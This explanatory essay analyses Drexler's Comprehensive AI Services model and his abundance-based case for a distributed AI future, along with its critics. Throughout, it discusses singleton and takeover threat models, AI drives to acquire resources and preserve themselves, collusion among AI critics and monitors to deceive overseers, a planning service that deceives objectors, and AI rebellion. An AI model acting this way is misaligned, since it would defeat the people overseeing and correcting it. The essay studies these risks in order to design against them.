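# Comprehensive AI services and Paretotopian abundance as a case for a distributed AI future

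## Background: the proposal and the terms it uses

Comprehensive AI services (CAIS) is a model of advanced artificial intelligence by the American engineer Eric Drexler. It describes general AI as a growing collection of services that each perform a limited task, including the task of developing new services. Drexler combines this model with the idea that AI could multiply the world's resources so greatly that rival powers would have little to gain by fighting over them. He uses both to argue for a distributed outcome of the AI transition, in which several independent powers keep control of advanced AI and none rules the rest. The alternative is a single controller, meaning one state, organisation or AI system that can decide what happens worldwide.

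### How the proposal developed

Drexler (born 1955) is most famous for his work on atomically precise manufacturing, according to the EA Forum's entry *Eric Drexler*. This proposed technology would build things by guiding molecules into place. He later became a senior research fellow at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). According to *About the Author*, the biographical page of his essay series, he now studies the geopolitics of advanced AI at RAND Europe, a policy research organisation.

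In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), a talk at the London meeting of EA Global, a conference of the effective altruism movement, Drexler recalled discussing AI safety around 1990 with Marvin Minsky, the AI pioneer who chaired his doctoral committee. Minsky told him to write the ideas up. By his own account, Drexler procrastinated for decades before doing so in a series of Google Docs, which he shared between December 2016 and November 2018. FHI published the collected text as *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a technical report in 40 loosely connected sections. The report deals with how AI systems develop and how people might control them. None of its section titles concerns how rival states might share the gains.

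That half of the argument first appeared in Drexler's other talk at the same conference, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2018), which linked services, abundance and defensive weapons in one argument. He also said that governments were not ready to discuss any of it, and that the job for now was to prepare policies for when "reality will give a hard shove".

Since 2024, Drexler has developed the parts of the proposal in *AI Prospects*, a series of online essays. Topics include inspection that protects secrets (July 2024), resources (August 2024), preparing a change of national strategy (December 2024) and the case against betting on victory in an AI arms race (May 2025). After two years and 27 articles, he drew the series together in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*. He had the AI model Claude extract the core concepts from the earlier pieces, then steered and edited the result.

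### Why a single controller seemed the likely ending

Drexler wanted to replace a picture of AI that owes most to Nick Bostrom, a philosopher and colleague of his at FHI. It began with the statistician I. J. Good, who suggested in the 1960s that a machine better than people at designing machines could design even better ones, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Later writers, including Bostrom, explored what would happen if this loop ran inside a single AI system that also acted in the world.

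*Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a university reconstruction of Bostrom's reasoning, lays out the main steps. A system that improves itself far enough could control any resource on Earth, including people. Its intelligence would not determine its goals, so nobody could assume it would be benevolent. Staying in existence and acquiring resources would help achieve many different final goals, so a wide range of such systems would try to take control.

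If improvement compounds inside one system, a small head start can grow into a gap that nobody closes. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) suggests that a lead of months might be long enough for the front-runner to deal with every competitor. Bostrom calls this a decisive strategic advantage, which a participant in Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading group on the book, described as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination". The book holds that the leading project could win this advantage even if progress were not especially fast.

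The resulting world is a "singleton". Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defined this as a world order with one decision-making agency at the top, able to prevent any threat to its supremacy and to control the major features of its domain. He thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form one. He named a decisive lead in AI or nanotechnology as one route, citing Drexler's *Engines of Creation*.

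Bostrom saw advantages in a singleton. It could stop arms races and prevent one group from using a new technology to seize everything, while many independent powers might never manage either. But if a singleton goes wrong, the whole civilisation goes wrong, with no neighbours to overtake it or take in its refugees. Anyone who prefers several powers still has to explain how they would avoid arms races without a ruler. Bostrom's term is broad enough to cover a democratic world republic and even a universal, self-enforcing moral code, so a strict enough treaty among independent states might count. Drexler's proposal conflicts with the narrower idea of a singleton as one party in command.

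Members of Grace's reading group already disagreed about how much the case for a single winner depends on speed. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, agreed that a very fast jump in capability would probably give someone a decisive advantage, especially if it took the world by surprise. Without such a jump, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional, and he noted that even a 10,000-fold rise in productivity would leave a billion-dollar project with only a modest fraction of world output. The worry persists in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which lists AI-enabled autocracies among the challenges that could arrive in quick succession once AI speeds up research.

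### The basic terms

An AI service performs a bounded task with bounded resources in bounded time. Drexler's standard example is translating a book, which is a bounded task no matter how much history or chemistry the system must know to get the wording right.

A unified agent is a single AI system that pursues its own open-ended goals over time. An example would be a program with unrestricted internet access and a lasting goal of making as much money as possible. A system can plan and act without being a unified agent. A self-driving car does both, and in the 2018 talk on superintelligence Drexler called it an agent, but one that provides a service within limits.

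A Pareto improvement leaves at least one party better off and none worse off, as when two towns share the cost of a bridge they both want. Drexler extends this idea to a "Paretotopian outcome", a reachable future in which almost everyone is much better off than today and almost no one is worse off. Such a future need not be equal. In the 2018 talk on goal alignment, Drexler imagined billionaires who remain the richest and build starships, while the poor have only orbital spacecraft.

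Dominance is an advantage large enough to impose one's will on every rival. One member of Grace's reading group suggested as an example the United States in the first year of the atomic bomb, when it might have struck Soviet cities and rebuilt its stock of bombs before the Soviet Union recovered. Another member doubted this because the Soviet Union had already survived the loss of much of its army and industry in 1941 and 1942. People still disagree about this case even with the records open, and a government judging its chances beforehand knows much less.

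The last basic term, "security dilemma", comes from international relations. It is a situation in which steps one side takes for its own safety make the other side less safe. For instance, a country that builds a missile shield weakens its neighbour's ability to retaliate, and the neighbour responds by building more missiles.

### The argument in five premises

Drexler spreads the argument over the report, the talks and the essays. It comes apart into five premises, and each has its own job.

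1. Services suffice. A collection of AI services can do what a unified agent could do, including the work of improving AI. Drexler argued this in 2019 from the way AI research already divides into separate tasks. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* adds the "agency architecture", in which separate AI systems propose, criticise, execute and monitor plans while people choose among them. If the premise is true, nobody needs to build the machine that might become the single controller, and the feedback loop of improvement need not run inside one system with one owner.

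2. Abundance lowers the value of a larger share. If total resources grew perhaps a thousandfold, half of them would make a party so much richer than it is now that moving from half to nine-tenths would add comparatively little. This gives rivals a motive for restraint.

3. Uncertainty makes dominance a gamble. No government can be sure how fast algorithms will advance, what its rivals have in secret, whether its own intelligence reports are right, or how a conflict between AI systems would end. Drexler expects these unknowns to persist until it is too late to change course. The premise puts a price on grabbing for everything, because a party that tries and fails may lose the share it could have had by agreement.

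4. Verified defence can give security. Advanced AI would let states produce and deploy defensive systems quickly and on a huge scale. "Structured transparency", a set of rules and tools that reveal agreed facts to agreed parties and keep other information secret, would let each state check that the others are not preparing to attack. The goal is defensive stability, a condition in which every major power can defend itself and none can profitably attack. Without it, even a country content with its share would have reason to fear a neighbour's.

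5. The arrangement lasts. A settlement that broke down after ten years would only postpone the contest. Drexler held in 2019 that a well-prepared world, with security services at a superintelligent level, need not be vulnerable to takeover by agents that someone builds later. This premise is what turns a truce into a distributed outcome, and it has to meet Bostrom's suggestion that a singleton, once formed, might be stable for ever, while competition among independent powers could drift somewhere terrible.

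Abundance and uncertainty about who would win can partly substitute for each other as reasons for restraint. A government that is nearly certain of winning will hold back only if the extra share it would gain is worth almost nothing to it, while one that expects to lose will hold back even if the share is worth a lot. Nothing can replace verified defence in the same way, because fear of attack can drive an arms race even between parties that want nothing from each other. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* concedes that deterrence has kept the nuclear peace without such defences, but treats deterrence as fragile.

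The first premise is also weaker than it may look, because it removes only one reason to expect a single controller. The 2019 report states that automated AI research is compatible with both strong and weak centralisation, that accelerating progress could concentrate capabilities heavily, and that AI could provide decisive strategic advantages. A company or a state could run a perfectly obedient set of services and use them to rule everyone else. Whether that happens depends on the later premises and on who owns the services. *How and why to read Drexler on AI*, though sympathetic, describes the question of ownership as underexplored in his work.

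### The limits of the claim and how to test it

Drexler describes his method as conditional analysis, in which he assumes a good outcome and works backwards to what it would require. He does not predict that the outcome will happen. "Predictions and odds are for spectators; participants weigh options," he writes in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*. The objection that great powers are unlikely to cooperate therefore does not refute his claim as he states it. But claiming only that the outcome is possible makes the proposal harder to test, because a great deal of discouraging evidence can accumulate without disproving it. It also leaves a reader who has to choose a policy without the odds that the choice may depend on.

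Drexler also does not think that wealth brings peace by itself. In his view, abundance addresses motivation but does not solve the problem of security. *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, the August 2024 essay that shares its title with the talk, calls competition for resources only one cause of conflict and says that the desire for power over other people remains a problem. It asserts that defensive stability is possible between parties with very unequal resources, but leaves the demonstration for elsewhere.

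Drexler accepts that an AI system with persistent, unbounded goals would tend to gather resources and protect itself, much as Bostrom feared, and that someone may build one. But he denies that high capability requires such goals. The 2019 report also has a section on the dangers of AI services, which covers bad actors, addictive applications and the possibility that good AI services would make dangerous agents easier to build.

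The premises call for different kinds of evidence. Theory can show whether services could in principle match a unified agent, while the products that companies deploy show whether developers build that way. The diminishing value of a larger share follows arithmetically from an assumption about how people value wealth, but experiments and the record of real leaders are needed to show whether anyone chooses accordingly. Forecasts and models of arms races bear on the gamble for dominance. Evidence for verified defence has to come from technical trials and past arms control. Durability has no direct precedent, so the evidence for it has to come from models and historical comparison. Establishing one premise does not establish another. For example, a proof that two rational rivals should share the gains does not show that an inspector could find a hidden data centre.

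## The theoretical case that AI services can replace a unified agent

Drexler argues that a collection of AI services could match a unified agent, based on how people divide the work of building AI. Laboratory staff design training algorithms, write benchmarks, search for better network architectures, design chips, consult customers and test prototypes. He points out that these tasks are only loosely connected, and none of them requires a worker who can do everything.

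### How automated research could lead to general ability

Drexler's argument begins with the assumption that advances in AI will let machines take over human tasks one by one. AI research consists of human tasks, so machines would gradually take it over too. When Drexler wrote his report, programs could already search for better network designs and training procedures, although people still had to define the search space. Each task that machines take over speeds up work on the rest, so his argument does not depend on full automation.

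Better tools then help make even better tools. This is I. J. Good's feedback loop, but no system in it has to rewrite itself, since each program can stay the same until somebody replaces it. For example, one program might devise a training method, developers might use the method to train a chip-design program, and the new chips would make the next round of research cheaper.

Drexler supports this by separating learning from competence. An expert who lost the ability to form long-term memories could still give brilliant answers, and AI developers separate the two when they train a model, freeze it and release copies. Self-driving cars show why developers might prefer this. If a thousand cars send their data to one development centre, the centre gathers it a thousand times faster than a single car could, and it can test the next version before any car uses it.

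Drexler thinks human control need not slow down a fast research loop, because supervisors can set the aims of research and inspect its products without approving every experiment. He limits this claim to basic research, whose products are algorithms and components with no direct effect on the outside world, so it assumes that research systems stay inside the laboratory.

Generality comes from a service that develops new services. If someone needs a system to read damaged clay tablets and none exists, the development service would collect examples, train a model or combine existing ones, test the result and add it to the collection. No single service can do everything, but the collection can grow to cover any task. In his 2018 talk on superintelligence, Drexler explained that "comprehensive" in CAIS plays the same role as "general" in artificial general intelligence (AGI). He avoided the term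 AGI because people take it to mean an agent.

Part of this case is true by definition, because Drexler counts as a service anything useful that an AGI agent could do for a client, including coordinating other services behind one smooth interface. He writes that anyone who thinks an agent could offer more has either misunderstood the model or doubts that it is feasible or coherent. The substantive claim is that the collection of services could do the work as well as a unified agent, without taking longer or costing more. This does not follow from the definition, and most of the objections concern it.

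His argument about which abilities would come first is stronger. A system that could improve itself would need skill at developing AI, and it would have that skill before it had the much wider abilities needed to seize power. Its makers could use that skill in ordinary research straight away.

### Why a bounded task need not produce a drive for resources

Translation, the standard example of a service, shows how a system can have broad knowledge without wider aims. Drexler cites a Google system that handled 12 language pairs and represented sentences with the same meaning in similar ways across languages. The training examples and scoring method conveyed the task, so nobody had to define translation formally. The system's task ends when it has translated the text, however broad its knowledge. Spending time acquiring extra computers would only make the translation slower and more expensive,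 so developers who select for speed and quality would tend to eliminate that behaviour.

Bostrom's argument for dangerous drives applies only to goals that concern the future. Drexler uses Bostrom's own orthogonality thesis to argue against extending that argument to all highly intelligent systems. If intelligence does not determine goals, as the thesis holds, a highly intelligent system can have a goal that ends within the day.

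A common reply, based on a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, is that any sufficiently rational system will act as a utility maximiser. The theorem shows that if an agent's choices meet certain consistency conditions, it acts as though it gave every outcome *o* a number U(*o*) and chose the action *a* with the highest expected value, Σ P(*o* | *a*) U(*o*). But the theorem does not restrict what U measures. Drexler notes that a system meets the conditions if it does nothing, values all outcomes equally or acts only once. A translation service's U could depend entirely on the quality of the page it returns.

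This shows that intelligence and consistency do not by themselves produce a drive for resources, but not that training will reliably produce systems whose goals are limited to the task. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who summarised the report, pointed out that people worry about systems that keep learning or planning while in use, for example by using an external memory. Freezing the trained model would not rule that out. Selection for efficiency helps against behaviour that wastes noticeable time, but a bad tendency that appears once in a million tasks would waste almost none and could survive.

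A harmless service could also produce a harmful plan. In the discussion below Shah's summary, the commenter Wei Dai asked what would stop a planning service, if told to cure cancer, from returning a plan that involved human extinction and deceiving anyone who might object. The planner would not need dangerous goals to do this. Shah thought this should be easier to deal with than a planner that had such goals, but admitted he could not really say why. Drexler's answer is that nobody has to assign "cure cancer" as one job. Medical research already consists of separate experiments, trials and funding decisions, with regulators and ethical rules in between. On this view, safety depends heavily on how people arrange the work.

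### Building a power grid with an agency architecture

Drexler recommends the agency architecture. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* models it on how people already run large projects that nobody involved fully understands, such as sending a spacecraft to the Moon.

Suppose a country has to double the capacity of its grid in ten years. Officials describe what they want in ordinary language, and a service turns this into technical requirements, such as the load on a winter evening and the longest acceptable power cut. Several planning services then compete. One proposes long transmission lines from a windy coast, another solar farms with batteries near each city, and a third nuclear plants on the sites of old coal stations. Other services look for faults in these plans. One simulates an ice storm that brings down two of the long lines at once, and another finds that the country has too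 few welders for the nuclear plants.

The government picks one of the plans or sends them all back. Other services then receive bounded jobs, such as surveying a route by June for a fixed sum, designing a substation or scheduling cranes. Monitoring services compare the results with the plan and report to people who can change it. Since the plan includes a process for revising it, cancelling a transmission line is a normal event. The service that designed the substation has finished its job and has no stake in whether anyone builds it. This is how Drexler deals with "corrigibility", the problem of making an AI system that lets people correct it or switch it off.

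People's choices mean little if their advisers manipulate them, so Drexler proposes scoring advice in a way that doesn't reward manipulation. If a plan has value *V* when adopted, and the government adopts it with probability *p*, an adviser scored on results expects a score of roughly *p* × *V*. It can therefore gain by raising *p* through flattery or by leaving out a risk. An adviser scored on *V* alone gains nothing from persuasion. Drexler concedes that the market may still reward the wrong kind of adviser, since companies that compete for customers have reason to sell advice that people enjoy hearing.

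Operating the finished grid fits the pattern less easily than building it. Something has to balance supply and demand from second to second for decades, and no person can approve each adjustment. Unlike translation, this work has no natural end, so people would have to impose limits on it. Engineers could, for example, give a control service fixed voltage limits and a mandate that they renew every month.

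### Why diverse critics are supposed to prevent collusion

The architecture fails if planners, critics and monitors work together to deceive their users. Drexler thinks collusion is easiest among a few similar systems that share a history, deal with each other repeatedly and can see what the others do. Collusion is also easier if the deception can survive a few defectors. Designers can reverse each of these conditions by using many systems with different training and opposed tasks, giving each one only the information it needs, and running fresh copies that have no memory of earlier cases. A single honest critic might then be enough to expose a bad plan.

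Drexler also responds to the idea that superintelligent systems would find a way to coordinate even if they could not communicate. He argues that systems clever enough to infer that others like them exist would also infer that critics unlike them exist, and would see that deception was risky.

Using several critics to check an AI's plan works better when their errors are independent. Suppose that ten critics examine a deceptive plan and each has a 50% chance of letting it pass. The chance that all ten let it pass is about one in a thousand if their decisions are independent, but one in two if they are copies of one model that respond in the same way. Drexler lists similarity among the conditions that make collusion easier, and it has become harder to avoid now that many products run on the same few foundation models, which are large general models that developers adapt to particular uses.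 Critics with the same blind spot can also miss the same fault without colluding.

The argument shows that collusion is not inevitable and gives designers a goal. Only observation of deployed systems can show whether designers will pay for real diversity and whether the systems will use only the channels they were given.

### The pressure to turn tools into agents

The best-known objection concerns "tool AI", an idea that the philanthropic researcher Holden Karnofsky developed in the early 2010s. A tool works out which action would best achieve some aim and displays the answer, while an agent also carries out the action. Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which suggests a route and leaves the driving to the user. Gwern Branwen, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that AIs will not remain tools, because agents will be more profitable and more intelligent.

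The economic half of Branwen's case rests on Amdahl's law. If human review takes up a share *h* of the time a process needs, speeding up everything else can make the whole process at most 1/*h* times as fast. A trading firm whose staff account for half the delay can at most double its speed this way. People may also stop adding anything useful. Branwen describes how chess players who worked with computers at first chose most moves themselves, but later picked among the computer's suggestions. From about 2007, human mistakes, including slips of the mouse, increasingly decided games. He also thinks customers want to arrive at their destination, and that advice about the route is only a substitute.

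The other half concerns intelligence. A system learns more efficiently if it can choose which data to study, which experiment to run next and how long to think. Branwen adds a short proof that the best agent must do at least as well as the best tool, because an agent can always choose only to answer questions. He notes that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting helps.

Much of Branwen's argument does not refute Drexler's model, because services, unlike tools, may take actions such as driving cars and placing orders. A system can also choose its own data and experiments within a bounded task, so the advantages Branwen lists do not require open-ended goals. His proof compares only what the systems can do, but buyers also care about the chance of a disaster.

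*Tools want to become agents* makes a narrower argument about planning. An AI asked to plan the most effective use of its owner's resources will find that the most effective resource is the AI itself, so its best plan may be to let the AI act. In an agency architecture, critics would examine such a plan and people could refuse it, but it is doubtful that they would if the plan really is the best one on offer. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that AI companies are deliberately making their systems more agentic because their users want it, and that training AI systems to be more effective tends to make them more driven. The training effect would be a more serious problem for Drexler than customer demand, because developers who set out to build a bounded service might get a more driven system instead.

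### Whether separate services could compete with one system

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who had discussed the model with Drexler several times, summed up his doubts in *Comments on CAIS* (2019). He argued that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, but weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. He broadly agreed that services would replace people in most difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman system, but he doubted that the model would still apply after that.

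Ngo's main reason is that many tasks do not divide neatly into parts. While writing his comments, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went, and he could not see how one service would do the understanding and another the writing. Even if a system has parts, people may not be clever enough to specify the best ones. Developers had already found that "end-to-end" training, in which a system learns a whole task without a human plan for its internal steps, often beat more structured designs. For the same reason, Shah expected a single agent to outperform services at most tasks once somebody could build it.

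Drexler accepts end-to-end training for a particular task, but he argues that a general system has many tasks and that skills learned in one setting help in another. A car trained only on roads will rarely encounter a child chasing a ball, but a component that has learned how people behave in playgrounds can predict what the child will do. This is a good argument for learning from many settings but a weaker one for separate components, because one large model can learn from both roads and playgrounds.

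Foundation models have settled part of this dispute in Ngo's favour, since a single model can now translate, write software and plan. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* calls the change major but consistent with CAIS, and expects some specialisation to survive because general models cost more to run. It makes an exception for jobs such as running a company, which probably reward very broad ability. This exception is a problem for Drexler's argument, because those are the jobs where an AI system with its own goals could do the most harm.

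Drexler's account of AI services can survive the shift to general models if the limits come from the task a system is assigned. He already held in 2019 that a system with broad knowledge could perform a narrow task, and a general model can be given a bounded job, as a versatile employee can. But one of his safety arguments no longer applies. He wrote that skills far from a system's task would be reliably absent, so nobody need fear a translation program's skill at steering vehicles. A general model does have unwanted skills, so something else has to prevent their use.

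Ngo also asks what would combine the services. An overseer that assigns work to all the others would need broad knowledge and superhuman planning ability, and might have to carry out very long tasks, so it would look much like the unified agent the model was supposed to avoid. He guesses that Drexler would divide the overseer into bounded services too, which would return them to their disagreement about how well divided services could compete.

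### Whether leaders would keep strategic decisions

The pressure on human decision-makers to hand decisions to AI may be harder to resist than any technical pressure towards agents. Drexler accepts that this pressure applies to tactical decisions such as launching a defensive missile, where a slow response can mean defeat. But he argues that quality matters more than speed in strategy. The United States has revised its nuclear strategy over decades, although the strategy itself provides for very fast action. An AI system that could make excellent decisions could also give a leader a list of excellent options, and even a hurried leader could pick one. Drexler expects senior people to keep their authority because giving it up would add risk for little benefit.

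Ngo predicts the opposite for companies. Once chief executives can no longer improve on an AI system's advice, companies have no reason to keep paying them. Separate systems might then merge into a single decision-maker with an unbounded goal such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats.

Drexler and Ngo are partly talking about different people. Drexler means leaders who do not want to give up power, while Ngo means owners who can dismiss a manager. A president or a founder with a controlling stake may well keep power. But a leader can also keep formal authority while approving whichever option is listed first, and Branwen's example of chess players suggests that overruling a much better adviser usually makes things worse. Leaders would then have to accept some losses to keep a real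 choice, which is hardest when a rival has stopped doing so.

### Whether a system of services could itself become an agent

Drexler argues that a group of rational agents need not act as one rational agent. He is responding to the concern that AI services could together behave like an agent with aims that nobody gave it, even if every service is safe and leaders keep their authority. There is no standard way to add up the agents' utilities, and game theory has many cases in which each party acts sensibly and all end up worse off. A client can also consult one service and then its competitor, which would make no sense if they were a single mind.

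This refutes the claim that a collection must be an agent. Yet companies pursue profit for decades even though the people in them compete with and criticise one another. Drexler similarly grants that the world economy as a whole already tends to acquire resources and improve its technology. He calls this tendency a tropism, like a plant's growth towards light, and distinguishes it from a will. He also lists unintended agent-like behaviour among the risks of his model, calls for more study of the conditions that produce it, and says there is no clear boundary between agents and non-agents.

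People might also build an agent on purpose. Drexler considers profit-maximizing programs a particularly difficult case, and thinks it likely that somebody will create an AGI agent unless others actively prevent it. He hopes the world will already have strong AI security services by then. Wei Dai objected, again in the discussion of Shah's summary, that somebody could assemble an agent from services almost as soon as the services existed, leaving no time to prepare. Drexler's case for a delay relies on the view that AGI agents, unlike services, need conceptual breakthroughs. Shah agreed with Dai that the timing was crucial, and thought the report supported Drexler's position but did not make a compelling case for it.

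### From "no unified agent" to "no single controller"

Even if Drexler is right on every point so far, a distributed outcome does not follow. Suppose, in the power grid example, that one ministry owns all the services. It asks for ways to end protests in a rebellious city. The planners suggest cutting off the electricity, critics point out that the hospital has its own generators, the minister chooses a date, and a control service cuts the power as a bounded task, within its time limit and budget. No component has a goal of its own and nobody has lost control of the services, but if the ministry could do this to every city in the world, it would be a single controller.

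Critics inside an agency architecture check whether a plan serves the purposes of the people who commissioned it, and they protect others only if those people want them to. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* counts it as an advantage that AI systems can be steadier and more steerable than people, who have personal agendas and ambitions, but these qualities could also make a ruler's position easier. Rulers have always depended on soldiers and officials, some of whom refuse orders, and reliable services would remove that obstacle.

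Drexler acknowledges in his preface that his approach makes the choices of AI systems look relatively manageable and draws attention to what humans might do with those systems' capabilities. He also separates "supercapabilities", which are enormous by present standards, from "superpowers", which exceed the combined abilities of the rest of the world. Superintelligence brings supercapabilities, but it brings superpowers only if everyone else is far behind, and accelerating research could open that gap. Shah likewise took the report to be about accidents with AGI and allowed that somebody might try, perhaps successfully, to take over the world with services alone.

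Unified agents would not guarantee a single controller either, because several of similar strength might hold one another in check. The first premise closes off one route to a single controller, in which people build an AI system because they think they have to and it then takes power for its own ends. Closing off the route through human ownership would require several independent powers to own advanced services, with none able to pull far ahead and each having a reason to leave the others alone.

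## The utility model of dividing a thousandfold gain

Drexler's argument that abundance gives rivals a motive for restraint rests on a simple model of two parties dividing a quantity of resources. He presented the model in his 2018 talk on goal alignment and again, with an important footnote, in the 2024 essay *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*.

### Two parties and a growing total

Parties A and B each hold half of one unit of resources. While the total is fixed, A can gain only what B loses. Now suppose the total grows by 50%. An equal split gives each party 0.75 units, so both are better off. But if A takes 90%, B is left with 0.15 units, less than a third of what it has today, and has good reason to fight.

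If the total grows a thousandfold, B can get a bad deal and still be far better off. If A takes 90% of the 1,000 units, B has 100, which is 200 times the half unit it started with. At that split, B breaks even when the total grows fivefold, because a tenth of five units is half a unit.

Drexler points out that the growth in total resources determines which of two kinds of greed harms B more. After 50% growth, A harms B less by taking all the new resources, which leaves B with its original half unit, than by taking 90% of the total. After thousandfold growth, taking all the new resources harms B much more, because B still has half a unit but would have 100 if A took 90% of the total.

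Drexler compares these outcomes using logarithmic utility, in which every doubling of resources is worth the same. Going from $100,000 to $200,000 is worth as much as going from $100 million to $200 million. Under linear utility, every dollar is worth the same, so the second step is worth a thousand times as much as the first. The table gives each party's holdings, with the change in logarithmic utility from today in brackets.

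| Share of the new total | Total grows by 50% | Total grows a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.35 (+0.99) | 900 (+7.50) |
| 50% | 0.75 (+0.41) | 500 (+6.91) |
| 10% | 0.15 (−1.20) | 100 (+5.30) |

Under linear utility, greed becomes more tempting as the total grows, since taking 90% instead of half gives A an extra 0.6 units after 50% growth and an extra 400 after thousandfold growth. Under logarithmic utility, taking the larger share more than doubles A's gain in utility after 50% growth, but adds only about 9% to it after thousandfold growth. Drexler therefore concludes that securing a reasonable share matters much more than enlarging it.

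### Drexler's footnote on how the outcomes look from today

The extra utility from taking 90% instead of 50% is about 0.59 in both columns. For a total of *G*, the difference is ln(0.9*G*) − ln(0.5*G*) = ln 1.8, where ln is the natural logarithm, so it doesn't depend on *G*. Growth makes this difference small relative to the utility A would gain with 50%, but it doesn't reduce what A gains by choosing the larger share.

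Drexler concedes this in the footnote. He imagines someone who receives $100,000 a year for personal consumption and might double it, and then the same person about to receive either $100 million or $200 million. Logarithmic utility treats the two differences as equal, yet he thinks most people would care far more about the first. He concludes that the value of an outcome depends on the situation from which people view it, and that a fixed utility function misses this.

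He is probably right about most people, but a fixed function can produce the same judgement if it flattens faster than a logarithm. If someone with resources *c* has utility −1/*c*, for example, doubling $100,000 is worth a thousand times as much as doubling $100 million. With such a function, a rich party stays relatively content after the boom. But if the judgement depends on people's viewpoint, that viewpoint will shift as they get richer, and the owner of $100 million may come to want the next $100 million as badly as they wanted the first raise.

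Drexler's argument therefore depends on leaders foreseeing most of the growth before they settle how to share it, so that they in effect make one decision about the whole expansion. Thousandfold growth is about ten doublings. If rivals divided the total again at each doubling, a party whose share fell from 50% to 10% in any round would drop from 0.5 units to 0.2, counting the total before that round as 1 unit. Every round would then look like an ordinary fight over resources.

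### The odds at which a gamble for 90% pays

Drexler also argues that "greed brings risk", and that allowing for this risk makes the expected gain from trying to grab everything negative. His model has no probabilities in it, but they are easy to add. Suppose that a party can have half the total for certain, or can try for 90% with a probability *p* of success. Call the sure amount *s*, the winning amount *w* and the fallback outcome *f*. Under logarithmic utility, the gamble is better if

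*p* > ln(*s*/*f*) / ln(*w*/*f*).

If the loser still gets 10% of the same total, the threshold is ln 5 / ln 9, or 73%. Growth doesn't change the threshold, because it multiplies all three amounts equally and cancels out. A government with a 75% chance of winning should gamble, whether the world is about to become a thousand times richer or stay as it is.

Abundance does deter a bid if the loser misses out on it. Suppose a failed bid leaves a party with a tenth of its present holdings, because war destroys most of them and the winners shut it out of the boom. The threshold chance of success for a bid is then 80% without growth and 94% with thousandfold growth, so growth cuts the acceptable risk of failure from 20% to 6%. Most of this deterrent comes from exclusion from the boom, since the threshold would still be 92% if the loser kept its present holdings but gained nothing more. Under linear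 utility, growth raises the threshold only from 53% to 56%.

Both kinds of utility belong to a family called constant relative risk aversion. The formula is

*u*(*c*) = *c*^(1−γ) / (1−γ),

with ln *c* taking its place when γ is 1. The coefficient γ measures how strongly someone dislikes risk, and linear utility is the case where γ is 0. People with this kind of utility treat a bet on a given fraction of their wealth the same way however rich they are. Sinn (1985), in *Psychophysical Laws in Risk Theory*, derived it from Weber's law, the finding in psychology that people notice changes in proportion to what is already there, as when they compare weights.

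The next table applies the formula to Drexler's division. The coefficients above zero come from *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a study of economic growth and extinction risk. It describes the range from 0.7 to 2 as comfortably covering reasonable estimates.

| Coefficient γ | Loser keeps 10% of the total, with any growth | Loser keeps a tenth of present holdings, no growth | Loser keeps a tenth of present holdings, thousandfold growth |
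|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (linear) | 50% | 53% | 56% |
| 0.7 | 67% | 72% | 83% |
| 1 (logarithmic) | 73% | 80% | 94% |
| 1.5 | 83% | 89% | 99.7% |
| 2 | 90% | 95% | over 99.99% |

With constant relative risk aversion, abundance deters a gamble only to the extent that a failed gamble forfeits that abundance. How strongly it can deter depends on whether γ reaches 1. If γ is below 1, the threshold never rises above (5/9)^(1−γ), however large the boom. When γ is 0.7, that limit is 84%. If γ is 1 or above, the threshold approaches 100% as the boom grows. The argument therefore depends heavily on measured risk attitudes, and averages may mislead because, as *The Economics of p(doom)* points out, a few people with exceptionally low risk aversion might make the decisions about advanced AI.

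The formula also gives strange results near zero. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), a study of AI agents in a game of shared risk, compares a guaranteed payment of 20 with a gamble that pays 40 or nothing. If the chance of getting nothing is 10%, a player needs a γ of at least 0.85 to prefer the guaranteed 20. If γ is 1 (the logarithm) or higher, any chance of getting nothing rules out the gamble, even one in a billion. In Drexler's example of a conflict that destroys the world, this would rule out every bid for dominance, with or without abundance. Nuclear powers plainly accept some chance of annihilation, so the logarithm is a poor guide to how governments weigh total loss.

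### When the share is not sure

These thresholds apply only if the rivals are certain to keep their agreement. If they keep it with probability *q*, and a betrayed party ends up with the same fallback as a defeated one, each threshold is multiplied by *q*. The 94% threshold falls to 75% if the agreement has an 80% chance of holding, and to 47% if it has an even chance.

*Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, makes a similar comparison in a proposal to pay AI systems not to rebel. In one example, an AI has a 50% chance of taking over the universe if it rebels, and a 51% chance that people would honour an offer of payment if it doesn't. If the AI is risk-averse enough, an offer of $394 will keep it from rebelling. This depends on its utility having a low ceiling, because without a ceiling, a large enough prize would tempt it to rebel whatever the offer.

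Logarithmic utility has no ceiling, so the prospect of abundance can encourage a party to gamble if it sees no agreement on offer. Suppose it expects to keep its present half unit if it holds back, and to fall to a tenth of that if it tries and fails. Without growth, it needs an 80% chance of winning 90% of the total to justify the gamble. If winning brings 90% of a total a thousand times larger, a 24% chance is enough. Drexler's case for restraint therefore depends on how rivals could come to trust an agreement, which is a bargaining problem.

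### Wants that abundance can satisfy

Drexler adds that some desires are satiable, which could help his argument more than logarithmic utility does. *Risk-Averse AIs* uses a function with constant absolute risk aversion, *u*(*c*) = 1 − *e*^(−α*c*), which levels off as resources increase. If α is 0.01 in Drexler's units, a party with 500 units has over 99% of the maximum possible satisfaction. Suppose again that the loser keeps 10% of the total. Without growth, the party should gamble if its chance of winning is above 50%. After thousandfold growth, it needs a 98% chance, so abundance deters the gamble even though the loser shares in it.

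Forethought recommends this function as a target for training AI systems, but calls it a bad model of human preferences. Someone with such preferences would accept the same bets whether they had a dollar or a million dollars in the bank.

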